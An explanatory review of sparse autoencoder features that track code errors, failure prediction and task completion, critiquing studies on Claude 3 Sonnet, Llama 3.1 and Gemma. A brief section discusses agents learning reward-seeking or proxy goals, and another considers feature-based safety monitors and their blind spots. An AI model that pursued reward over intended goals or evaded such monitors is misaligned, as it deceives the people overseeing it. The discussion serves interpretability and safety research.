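# Sparse dictionary features for errors, failure and task completion in AI models

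## What is a dictionary feature, and what could it mean for one to track failure or success?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into many separate parts. Each part, called a dictionary feature, is a direction in the larger model's internal space, together with a number for how strongly that direction is present at a given moment. Many features have a subject that a person can name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, for neuroscience, and for more abstract things such as errors in code.

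A model that has a feature for errors in code might also have features for failure and success in general, whatever the programming language or task. Those features might influence what the model does. Testing this requires some technical tools and a careful definition of "tracking failure".

### The residual stream and superposition

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which passes up through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block or MLP, which processes each token separately. Each block takes the list as input and adds its result to it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the stream at any layer is therefore the sum of everything the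 earlier components have contributed, so one can hope to take the sum apart again. The numbers at one token and one layer are the model's activations there. Geometrically, they form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so interpreting a network one neuron at a time often fails. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. They demonstrated this by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent four times in five), it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%,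 it stored all five, in a pentagon.

Superposition causes interference, where one active feature looks like slight activity in neighbouring features. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so interference affects them little. Large models also have room for far more features than the toy model, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

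The case against interpreting single neurons is weaker than it used to be. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that a neuron's strongest activations can be about as coherent as those of a learned feature, and that neurons mix meanings mainly when they activate more weakly. Learned dictionaries still had a clear advantage for very specific concepts, such as a particular two-word phrase. It isn't obvious in advance whether "this attempt is failing" is that specific or is a broad concept that a few neurons could represent.

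### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature activations, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, feature i has an encoder direction eᵢ, a decoder direction dᵢ and an offset bᵢ:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, c is a constant vector, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

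Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on most tokens, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Newer variants enforce sparsity by changing the ReLU step or by keeping only the k strongest features, as *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) explains.

A toy example with three features and a two-dimensional activation, x = (3, 2), shows the whole procedure. Suppose the SAE has learned the directions below for three features with invented names. Each feature's encoder and decoder directions are equal, and all offsets are zero.

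| Feature | Direction | Direction · x | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Mistake | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| French prose | (−0.6, −0.8) | −3.4 | 0 |

The decoder rebuilds the input exactly, as 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5.

Ablation removes a feature's contribution from an activation. Ablating "mistake" leaves (3, 0), which still represents code but no longer represents a mistake. If the model behaves differently when it continues from this edited activation, its original behaviour depended on the contribution that was removed.

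Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation. Adding 5 units of "French prose" moves the original activation to (3, 2) + (−3, −4) = (0, −2). Encoding that point gives 0 for code, 0 for mistake and 1.6 for French, so steering has unintentionally turned off the other two features. Real models have more dimensions and their features overlap less, but strong steering can still have side effects. A common alternative is to clamp a feature to a chosen value. Clamping "mistake" at 6 moves the original activation to (3, 6).

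The toy dictionary can also fail. A program with French comments might have 3 units of code and 5 of French, which sum to (0, −4). The encoder outputs 3.2 units of French and no code, giving a squared reconstruction error of 5.76. Sparse dictionaries work to the extent that features which interfere like this rarely occur together.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. The largest had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. Because the rebuilt activations are inexact, substituting them for the originals would disturb the model even before any feature was ablated. One remedy is to keep the original activations and add only the change in each feature multiplied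 by its decoder direction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses this procedure with transcoders.

Whereas an SAE describes what an activation contains, a closely related model called a transcoder describes what an MLP block computes. It predicts the block's output from its input, using a sparse layer of features in between (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024).

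### Labels, probes and scores

Training produces features without names. A person or another language model later labels a feature with a short description, usually after looking at the texts that activate it. *DECODE* (2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which anyone would label as typos. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a language model writes the label after seeing ten documents that activate the feature and ten that don't.

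A feature's label is a hypothesis and can be wrong. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) checks labels by giving a second model only the label and a passage and measuring how well it predicts whether the feature fires. A harder version of the test uses passages on which a similar feature fires instead. This version matters more for a supposed failure feature, because features for errors, apologies and the word "error" are easy to mix up.

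Researchers often start with an outcome rather than a feature. They train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, to predict a label such as "this program fails" from a model's activations. Studies commonly report three numbers for how well a probe or a single feature predicts the label.

- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real cases caught), at one chosen threshold.
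- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.
- Cohen's d is the difference between the average activations of two groups, divided by their pooled standard deviation. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76.

F1 depends heavily on the base rate, the share of cases that are positive. If 80% of programs fail, a detector that labels every program a failure has precision 0.8, recall 1 and an F1 of 0.89, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

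Even a very high AUROC can mislead about what a unit represents. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for individual neurons that detect particular two-word phrases and got a mean AUROC of 0.988. But the text on which each chosen neuron fired most strongly almost never contained the phrase. For dictionary features, the text with the strongest activation contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases.

### Recognising an error, predicting a failure, registering the end

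Suppose a language-model agent is repairing a program and opens a file in which someone has typed `totl` for `total`. Activity inside the model that marks the typo is *error recognition*, which responds to a mistake in the text regardless of who made it. The agent then misreads the specification and writes a patch that will fail its tests. Activity that distinguishes this patch from a sound one before any test has run is *failure prediction*. Finally, the agent reports that the work is done. Activity that marks this moment is a *completion signal*, and it can be just as strong when the patch is bad.

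The three come apart as the work proceeds:

| Moment | Mistake in the text being read? | Own attempt going to fail? | Task marked as finished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the file with the typo, will repair it correctly | Yes | No | No |
| Begins a patch from a misreading of the specification | Not yet | Yes | No |
| Submits that patch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Submits a correct repair instead | No | No | Yes |

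A feature that fires on a test log after it has printed "FAILED" may only be recognising the word. It can count as predicting the outcome only if it fires before the outcome is visible in the text.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, give a clear example of prediction, though they used single coordinates of the model's hidden state rather than dictionary features. They trained a small network to estimate a model's chance of success, then applied it to the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had begun its answer. The forecasts at that point were only moderately accurate, but they were about as accurate with less than 1% of the coordinates as with all of them. By the end of the answer, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

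### How general, and does it cause anything?

A feature that tracks failure or success could be general in three senses, each more demanding than the last. It could be general across surface forms, firing on a missing bracket in both Python and C, or on the same mistake described in English and in French. It could be general across kinds of task, firing on both a wrong step in algebra and a faulty loop, which have little in common except that both are wrong. It could also be general across environments. An agent in a code repository learns how it is doing from test logs, an agent booking a flight from a web page, and a robot from camera images, so a signal that held across all three could not depend on any particular wording or format. The coordinates that Xu and colleagues identified overlapped well above chance between two sets of mathematics problems and a set of multiple-choice science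 questions. This is some evidence of generality across tasks, but every one of those tasks is a question with a checkable answer, in a single kind of environment.

A feature can track an outcome closely without helping to cause it. For instance, long files are probably harder to repair than short ones, so a feature that responds to file length would predict failure, but ablating it might change nothing. Zhang and colleagues write, "Decodability is not causality", and rate probing as weak evidence about causes and direct intervention as strong evidence. Templeton and colleagues likewise ask that a feature's concept be reliably present when the feature fires, and that changing its activation change behaviour in the expected way.

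When Xu and colleagues set their top 1% of coordinates to zero in one early layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates lowered accuracy by about half a point on average. Factual recall barely changed in the one layer where they tested it. So the model needs those coordinates to reason, but it is much less clear that it uses them to forecast success. Xu and colleagues warn that the selected coordinates may overlap with ones that carry unusually large activations, in which case zeroing them could break the reasoning for unrelated reasons. A specific change in behavior would be stronger evidence of a forecast, such as an agent that rechecks its work when the failure signal rises and submits too early when an experimenter lowers it.

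### Why the answer matters for trained agents

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward, but different motives can produce the same behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe an agent rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a related disagreement about powerful AI systems. Some people expect them to pursue reward itself, while others expect them to have many habits, each tied to its own context.

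*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a reason to take the former view seriously. Training on many tasks may reinforce one widely applicable goal more often than any narrow one. *Physics of RL* turns this idea into a toy model, in which more varied training makes general reward-seeking more likely, provided that reward-seeking improves skill and carries over between tasks at least as well as local tricks do. The essay also points out that a model can learn well-rewarded actions without representing reward at all. Nobody has yet tested the essay's assumptions on real training runs.

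Features inside a model could help show whether an agent pursues a general goal. If one success signal were active across many tasks and steered behaviour in all of them, that would be evidence that it does. Separate signals for separate tasks would count against this. I would not give either finding too much weight, though, because noticing that work is going badly is useful to an agent whatever its goals, and an agent with no general goal could also have a shared signal.

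## What does the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to, and what does it change?

Templeton and colleagues found the code-error feature, 1M/1013764, in the smallest of their three dictionaries, which had about 1 million features. They looked among programming features because they could usually tell exactly whether code was correct.

### What activates the feature

The first prompt imitates an interactive Python session, in which a programmer types code after the marker `>>>` and Python prints the result underneath. The programmer defines a function that adds two numbers, misspells a variable and then calls the function:

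```
>>> def add(left, right):
...     return left + rihgt
...
>>> add(1, 2)
```

The feature fired at `rihgt` and stayed active almost continuously from there. It also fired on the same misspelling in C and in Scheme, a Lisp dialect that looks very different from Python (the sum is written `(+ left rihgt)`). It did not fire on "turn rihgt" in an English request about walking directions, so it doesn't respond to typos in general.

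The feature also fired on errors that weren't typos, such as `1 / 0` and `repeat("hello", -1)`, a call to print a message minus one times. In ordinary texts, Templeton and colleagues found it active on array overflows, writes to a null pointer, the addition of a string to a number, assertions of obvious falsehoods such as `1==2`, and programs stopping with a nonzero exit code, which tells the operating system that something went wrong.

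Few features in these dictionaries span as many programming languages as the code-error feature. Features for low-level Python syntax carried over somewhat to Java, but not to Haskell, which is less like Python. The researchers expected features to cover more languages the more abstract they were, but the code-error feature was the only concrete example they had found.

The evidence is still thin, consisting of six hand-written prompts, one of them in English, and a look through texts that activate the feature. Nobody measured sensitivity, meaning how reliably the feature fires when code contains an error. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring this for any feature because it requires an unbiased sample of texts that contain the concept. For four simpler features, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating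 passages per feature matched the label. They report no such ratings for the code-error feature, so its rate of false alarms is also unknown. They say they have not shown that it covers all coding errors, and they suspect that many features represent different kinds of error.

### What happens when researchers turn it up or down

Templeton and colleagues tested whether the feature affects behaviour by clamping it to multiples of its highest activation on the dictionary's training data. They ran three experiments with the `add` function.

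| Code in the prompt | Clamp | What the model wrote next |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 × maximum | An error message |
| Misspelt variable | −5 × maximum | `3`, the answer that correct code would give |
| Misspelt variable, plus an extra `>>>` | −5 × maximum | The function again, spelt correctly, and a new call to it |

In the first experiment, the steered model produced a stock error report that didn't match the code, rather than finding a subtle flaw in the function. The report was a `TypeError` for adding an integer to an integer, which Python allows. It also referred to line numbers in a file called `add.py`, although the programmer had typed the code straight into the session.

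In the second experiment, the unsteered model predicted Python's exact output, a `NameError` for the undefined name `rihgt`, so it had already detected the mistake. With the feature clamped to a negative value, it predicted the output of the program the programmer presumably meant to write.

A clamp to −5 times the maximum is much stronger than an ablation, so this result doesn't prove that the model needs the feature to notice the bug. Let m be the feature's maximum, a its activation on the faulty code, and d its direction. Ablation changes the model's activations by −a·d, while the clamp changes them by −(5m + a)·d. Since a is presumably no larger than m, the clamp moves the activations at least six times as far as ablation would. It also gives the feature a negative value, which the encoder cannot output. If Claude 3 Sonnet has many error features, as the researchers suspect, ablating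 this one might well leave the `NameError` in the model's output.

Templeton and colleagues report that interesting effects typically required clamping a feature outside its observed range. They suspect this is because related features usually rise and fall together, whereas the experimenter changes only one. When a feature was clamped to around 100 times its observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever.

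The paper reports a better causal test for a different feature, 1M/697189, which fires on the names of functions that perform addition, including functions that only call another function that does. When the model had to work out the result of such code without clamping, this feature was among the ten with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The paper gives no such estimate for the code-error feature. Strong activation is weak evidence of a large effect, because across two other prompts the correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of ablating it was only about 0.12.

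Templeton and colleagues also compared dictionary features for seven concepts with steering vectors built without a dictionary. They took one or two examples with each concept and one or two without it, and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the vector. These vectors worked about as well as the dictionary features for two concepts. For the other five, including code errors, only the dictionary feature steered the model usefully, which counts in the code-error feature's favour. But the researchers tuned the strengths by hand and used very few examples, so a vector built from a proper dataset might do as well or better.

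The third experiment is the most surprising. The researchers call it "somewhat delicate" because it depends on details of the prompt, but they still take it as a sign of a deep connection between the feature and the model's understanding of bugs. The extra `>>>` indicates that typed code comes next rather than output, and the model could plausibly continue by retyping the function. Steering strongly away from "error" could then make the correct spelling more likely as the model copies the function. If so, the feature influences the code the model writes as well as the output it predicts.

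The repair appeared when the researchers suppressed the error feature. If an agent relied on this feature to notice mistakes, suppressing it should lead to fewer repairs, so this is still not a case of the model noticing its mistake and repairing it.

The experiments show error recognition in three programming languages, and they show that the feature's direction can change the model's prediction of what a program will print. They do not show failure prediction in the sense used here. The feature is active before any error message appears, so it may well predict that the program will fail, but the researchers, not the model, wrote that program. The prompts don't test whether the feature fires on a bug the model has just written, or while the model is on course to write one. None of them involves a finished task or an agent that could act on the signal.

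### Is the code wrong, or is an error message coming?

A narrower description of the feature, "an error message is coming", explains most of the same results as the more natural one, "this code is wrong". Language models learn by predicting text, and recorded programming sessions contain many error messages, so a feature that helps predict them would be useful to a model whether or not it represents whether the code is wrong.

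The prompts do little to distinguish the two descriptions. The Python, C and Scheme versions of the misspelling all end just where a computer would print something, after a function call or a command to compile the program. The typo in the English prompt wouldn't make a computer produce an error message, so under both descriptions we would expect the feature to be inactive there.

The feature is already active in the function's definition, but Python doesn't look up the name `rihgt` until the function runs, so the error message comes after the call on the last line. This timing rules out the simplest version of the narrow reading, that the feature means the next token starts an error message. The feature could still mean that an error message is coming soon.

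The best evidence for the broader reading is that the feature fired on `repeat("hello", -1)`, which raises no error. In Python, a loop set to run -1 times doesn't run at all, so the call prints nothing. But Claude 3 Sonnet may have wrongly expected an error. Having the unsteered model predict the output would have tested this.

The feature responds to exit codes, but a script that ends in `exit 1` is often correct, since this is how a script is supposed to report a failure. Some of the texts that activate the feature most strongly contain failures that the programmer clearly intended, such as a function named `thisFunctionCrashes`. A feature for program failure would activate in these cases, but it is harder to see why a feature for mistakes would.

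I think the narrow reading explains the steering results at least as well as the broad one. If the feature represents "an error message is coming", turning it up should produce an error message, though not necessarily one that fits the code, and turning it down should produce normal output.

A better experiment would cross the two properties, so that some wrong code runs without complaint and some correct code produces an error:

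| | Python prints an error | Python prints no error |
|---|---|---|
| **The code is wrong** | `add` returns `left + rihgt` | `add` returns `left - right` |
| **The code is right** | A function that is meant to reject negative numbers receives −1 | `add` returns `left + right` |

The two readings lead to the same predictions for the misspelt function and the correct one, but different ones for the other two functions. A wrong-code feature should fire on the function that silently subtracts but not on the one that properly rejects bad input, and an error-message feature should do the reverse. The feature might also be a mixture and fire on both. A serious version of this test would need hundreds of programs in several languages, including some from outside a terminal session. It should use only bugs that the model can point out when asked, since no feature can track a mistake that the model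 has missed.

Steering could also help if the model had to answer yes or no when asked whether a function is correct. An error message would make no sense as a reply, so if a positive clamp turned "yes" into "no", it would have changed the model's assessment of the code. Clamping the feature at fewer tokens would also help. Templeton and colleagues clamped it at every position, including the tokens the model was generating, so the clamp could have pushed the output towards an error message directly. If clamping only the function's definition had the same effect, that would suggest that later computation uses the feature as information about the code.

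### A second case: security vulnerabilities

Templeton and colleagues found another feature, 1M/570621, that fires on insecure code. Their search for it was more systematic than for the first feature. They fitted a linear classifier to feature activations on a small dataset of secure and vulnerable programs and looked for features that separated the two.

Clamping the feature to 5 times its maximum made the model write a short C program with a buffer overflow, a classic security flaw. The program copies the text "Hello, World!", which has 13 characters, into newly reserved memory. C marks the end of a text with an extra invisible character, so the copy needs 14 bytes. The unsteered model reserved 14, but the steered model reserved 13, so the copy writes one byte past the end. The steered program also never releases the memory, which is sloppy but not usually a security hole, so the feature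 may represent something broader than its name suggests.

The security-vulnerability feature is known to respond to a wider range of inputs outside code than the code-error feature. It responds to vulnerable programs, general discussion of security vulnerabilities, and even images of people getting around security measures, although the researchers trained the dictionary only on text. A separate feature in the same dictionary responds to the word "vulnerability" in security contexts, which makes it less likely that this one merely tracks the vocabulary. Templeton and colleagues see the feature's response to both abstract discussion and concrete examples as a reason for cautious optimism about safety, because if a dictionary's training data includes discussion of some danger, its features might also respond to real instances that the data lacked.

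This is encouraging but limited evidence about failure signals in general. It suggests that one feature can cover both a specific flaw and discussion of that kind of flaw. The steering result is also closer to the model's own performance than the earlier ones, because the model writes the faulty code itself. But making a model write a bug by turning a feature up doesn't show that the feature is active when the model writes a bug unprompted. The result also may not extend to failures at arbitrary tasks, which may lack the large vocabulary people use to discuss vulnerabilities.

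### Do the strongest examples give a feature the right name?

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (Aizi, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that naming features after their strongest examples can mislead. Aizi's main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Nearly every passage that activates it most strongly is about the bridge, but by the researchers' own ratings, the bridge is irrelevant to the median text on which the feature is active. The label fits well for fewer than 10% of activations, judging by eye from the published graph.

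The post then applies this to a safety monitor that shuts down an AI system when the code-error feature fires too often. The monitor would raise too many false alarms if its threshold were low and miss real errors if it were high. Any detector has this trade-off, but how bad it is depends on how the activations are distributed. Templeton and colleagues published no such distribution for the code-error feature, so Aizi is extrapolating from the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

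Templeton and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They expect very weak activations to mean little, and note that the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. Rounding weak activations down to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. A reader who replied to the post agreed that strength matters, and suggested weighting each activation by its size instead of counting them all equally. But the reader also objected to ignoring weak activations, because several other features that are weakly active together might represent a concept such as "code error". A monitor that watched one feature and discarded low values would then miss the concept.

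That reply describes the experiment on faulty code as an ablation of the code-error feature and counts it as evidence against this possibility. But the experiment used a −5 clamp, which the arithmetic above shows is much more forceful than an ablation. Such a clamp could override information held in other features, so the result doesn't show whether they hold any.

Aizi proposes a simple way to test the sensitivity of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which is to search a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and record how strongly the feature fires each time. The same test for the code-error feature would need a large collection of programs with known faults. This should be easier than testing features for most abstract concepts, because one can run a program and see what happens.

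The post also questions whether dictionaries find the same features consistently. Of 22 safety-related features that the paper lists from the smallest dictionary, Aizi could match only 7 to a feature listed from the largest. The lists were probably incomplete, as another reader objected, so the true overlap may be higher. The breadth of the code-error feature may also be partly a result of the dictionary's size, and not only a fact about Claude 3 Sonnet, because larger dictionaries tend to split broad features into narrower ones. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. A broad error feature might similarly split into one for undefined names, one for division by zero and so on.

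### An attempt to replicate the method on Llama 3.1

Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried the same methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model. They used public dictionaries with about 33,000 features for each of its 32 layers. Their experiments concern topics like coffee and tennis, so they test the method rather than the code-error feature.

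The basic results held up. A coffee feature in layer 18 fired on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly the more closely a sentence related to coffee. When Ronge and colleagues increased the feature's activation, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

Other features fit their labels less well. One in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee" but fired on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Turning it up far enough made the model name coffee as its favourite drink, which seems to confirm the label. But turning it down in a sentence about a funeral made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin", which changed the word and kept the concept.

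A wrong label passed a steering test because it predicted the same result as the right label on the test prompt. The same could have happened with the code-error feature, because right and wrong labels also predict the same result on prompts that end where Python is about to print something.

Labels were also poor at distinguishing similar features. Ronge and colleagues took five coffee features from a single layer and wrote a list of ten words or phrases to match each label. The matching feature responded more strongly than the other four for only two of the five lists. Features for bugs, exceptions, warnings and failed tests could be just as hard to tell apart by name.

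Steering was also sensitive to strength. Turning a tennis feature up slightly changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and it took twice that strength to get tennis. Another coffee feature worked at a strength of 5, gave tea at 6, and began to damage the grammar at 8. It would therefore be useful to know what the code-error feature does at values other than 3 and −5.

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and say the examples are not representative, so we can't use their study to estimate what share of features have misleading labels. Their model and dictionaries are also far smaller than Anthropic's, and some of the problems may shrink with scale.

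Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of dictionary features, lists a candidate for a closer replication. The feature comes from layer 17 of the same Llama model, in a larger dictionary of about 131,000 features, and its automatically generated label is "instances of error messages or exceptions in programming code". This label is close to the narrow reading of Claude's feature. Checking whether the feature responds to a function that silently subtracts would be a quick first test of whether the label is right.

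## Do such features detect faulty code in other models?

The evidence for the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet comes from a handful of prompts. Two later studies of small open models used hundreds of programs each. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (Melo, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) studies error recognition by testing whether dictionary features distinguish a buggy function from its repaired version. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) studies failure prediction by testing whether features active just before a model writes a program indicate that the program will fail. Both studies report high F1 scores, but some are about what a detector would get by calling every program faulty.

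### Telling buggy Java functions from their patches

Melo and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2B, using dictionaries that other researchers had trained. The dictionaries have 24,576 features per layer for GPT-2 Small and 16,384 for Gemma. The data came from three collections of Java bugs, restricted to bugs inside a single function. Each buggy function is paired with a patched version.

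| Collection | Bugs | Origin | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 488 | Open-source projects | 0.76 (GPT-2 Small) |
| GitBug-Java | 90 | Open-source commits from 2023 | 0.89 (Gemma 2B) |
| HumanEval | 162 | Bugs that researchers inserted on purpose | 0.67 (Gemma 2B) |

For every layer, they ran both versions of each function through the model and measured how much each feature's activation differed between them. With N pairs of functions, the score of feature j is

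Δⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ |fⱼ(buggyᵢ) − fⱼ(patchedᵢ)|

Melo and colleagues kept the k highest-scoring features and used them to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The forest had to label each function as buggy or patched without the other version for comparison. They trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, leaving the language model unchanged.

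Because this rule uses the absolute value of the change, it selects features that are sensitive to edits, whether or not they are more active on buggy code. For example, a feature that rises from 1 to 5 in one repair and falls from 5 to 1 in another scores 4, even though on average it is equally active on buggy and patched functions. The forest then has to learn any connection between the selected features and bugs.

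One example in the paper is a function that builds the web address of a database. In simplified form, the bug and its repair look like this:

```
// Buggy: adds the slash even if there is no database name
url += "/";
if (hasName) url += dbname;

// Patched
if (hasName) url += "/" + dbname;
```

Feature 6111 of GPT-2 Small is especially active where the buggy function joins pieces of the web address. Melo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can locate critical code. But the patched function joins the same pieces, so the feature could just as well represent building web addresses.

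Melo and colleagues also examined which features the forest relied on in layer 0, the earliest layer. For Gemma, a small number of features accounted for most of the forest's decisions, while for GPT-2 Small the importance was spread more widely. They suggest that Gemma represents the meaning of code particularly well in its early layers. Another possible explanation is that early features stay close to individual tokens and their neighbours, and that these are enough to separate the two classes. Repairs often add a check, so a classifier could do fairly well by detecting extra conditions, without using any information about what the function does. Melo and colleagues raise a similar concern, noting that SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers can yield features that look about as interpretable as those from trained transformers, so their own features may reflect superficial patterns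 in the input.

The F1 scores need a baseline, which the paper doesn't give. For a detector that flags every function as buggy, recall is 1 and precision equals the base rate p, so

F1 = 2 · p · 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

Every buggy function in the Java data has one patched partner, so p is 0.5 and the formula gives an F1 of 0.667 for a detector that flags everything. The forest's HumanEval score is also 0.67, but it may still have learned something there. A detector with precision and recall both at 0.67 has the same F1 and labels 67% of functions correctly, compared with 50% for one that flags everything.

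The other two scores are well above 0.667, but the higher one depends on very little data. Its test set is a fifth of 90 bugs, which is 18 bugs or 36 functions, so an F1 of 0.89 corresponds to about four mistakes. If the functions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy would be roughly 75% to 96%. Melo and colleagues also tried many layers and several values of k, and the best of many attempts on a small test set tends to look better than it is. Their forests beat three fine-tuned networks, but 72 training bugs are very few for fine-tuning networks of up to 345 million parameters.

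To test transfer, they trained a detector on one collection and measured the relative change in F1 when they applied it to another. The GPT-2 Small detectors lost the most F1 when applied to HumanEval. In other directions, their losses were comparable to those of the fine-tuned networks, and they transferred better than those networks from HumanEval to GitBug-Java. Gemma's detectors were more consistent than GPT-2 Small's. However, a small change in F1 is weak evidence of transfer on this data, because a detector that flags everything scores 0.667 on all three collections and so shows no change.

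Success on matched pairs may also be weak evidence that a feature can detect the bugs models write themselves. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, studied this in four models, using directions in the raw activations rather than dictionary features. Earlier work had found such directions by comparing reference solutions with a model's failed attempts, which also differ in style, variable names and algorithm. Ribeiro and colleagues instead made small edits to correct programs, such as changing `a + b` to `a - b`, so that the programs in each pair differed only in the fault.

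These cleaner pairs did not yield a better direction. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that use external libraries, a direction built from them accurately separated other such pairs but did not transfer to picking the correct program out of four candidates. The best prompt wording and the best place to read the activations also differed between the two benchmarks. If the same holds for dictionary features, a forest that separates Java bugs from their patches could still be poor at judging newly written code.

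### Predicting failure before the model writes any code

Tahimic and Cheng used Gemma-2-2b and Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of about 1,000 short programming tasks. Each prompt contained the task description, three tests and an opening comment to start the solution. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, then let the model write its program, always choosing the most likely next token. A program counted as correct if it passed all three tests. Gemma failed 70.1% of the problems.

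They used half of the problems to choose features, a tenth to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the rest for evaluation. They discarded features that were active on more than 2% of a sample of general text, then applied two selection rules.

The rule for choosing predictors was a t-statistic. For a feature that should indicate success, it is

t = (μ₊ − μ₋) / √(σ₊²/N₊ + σ₋²/N₋)

Here + stands for problems the model solved and − for those it failed, N is the number of problems, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's nonzero activations. The statistic is large if the feature, when active at all, is reliably stronger before a success. For steering they wanted features that behave more like switches, so they used a separation score, which ignores strength and compares how often a feature is active:

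s = (share of solved problems with the feature active) − (share of failed problems with it active)

A feature that is active on 60% of solved problems and 38% of failed ones scores 0.22. The same rules, with the signs reversed, apply to features that should indicate failure.

The two rules gave four different features. The predictors of success and failure had t-statistics of 5.1 and 5.7, and the two steering features had separation scores of 0.22 and 0.20. So the study does not show that any single feature both predicts failure and influences it.

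The t-statistics overstate the evidence because the search covered 26 layers with more than 16,000 features each. The largest of 400,000 purely random scores would typically be about 4.7. On fresh problems, which are a better test, both predictors had an AUROC of about 0.6. With some 400 evaluation problems, the standard error is around 0.03, so the features probably carry a little information.

Tahimic and Cheng nevertheless describe error detection as reliable, because the failure predictor had an F1 of 0.821. The success predictor reached only 0.504. They conclude that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly and has no matching representation of correct code. Applying the formula 2p/(1 + p) to their failure rates, which they don't do, suggests a simpler explanation:

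| Detector | Share of cases it should flag | F1 if it flags everything | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, base model | 70.1% | 0.824 | 0.821 |
| Success, base model | 29.9% | 0.460 | 0.504 |
| Failure, chat model | 61.6% | 0.762 | 0.772 |

The failure detector does slightly worse than one that flags everything, and the success detector does slightly better. The gap between 0.821 and 0.504 could therefore come entirely from failures being more common than successes.

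The failure detector's published recall is 0.985 and its precision is 0.703. If the model fails the evaluation problems at its overall rate, an alarm for developers based on this detector would go off for about 982 of every 1,000 problems, including about 292 of the 299 that the model solves. The success detector flags 83% of the solved problems and 62% of the failed ones, so at the chosen thresholds it separates the two groups better than the failure detector does.

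The same problem affects the claim that the detector still works after fine-tuning. Tahimic and Cheng applied the base model's dictionaries to the version of Gemma that Google had trained to follow instructions, and the failure detector's F1 was 0.772. But that model fails 61.6% of the problems, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.762.

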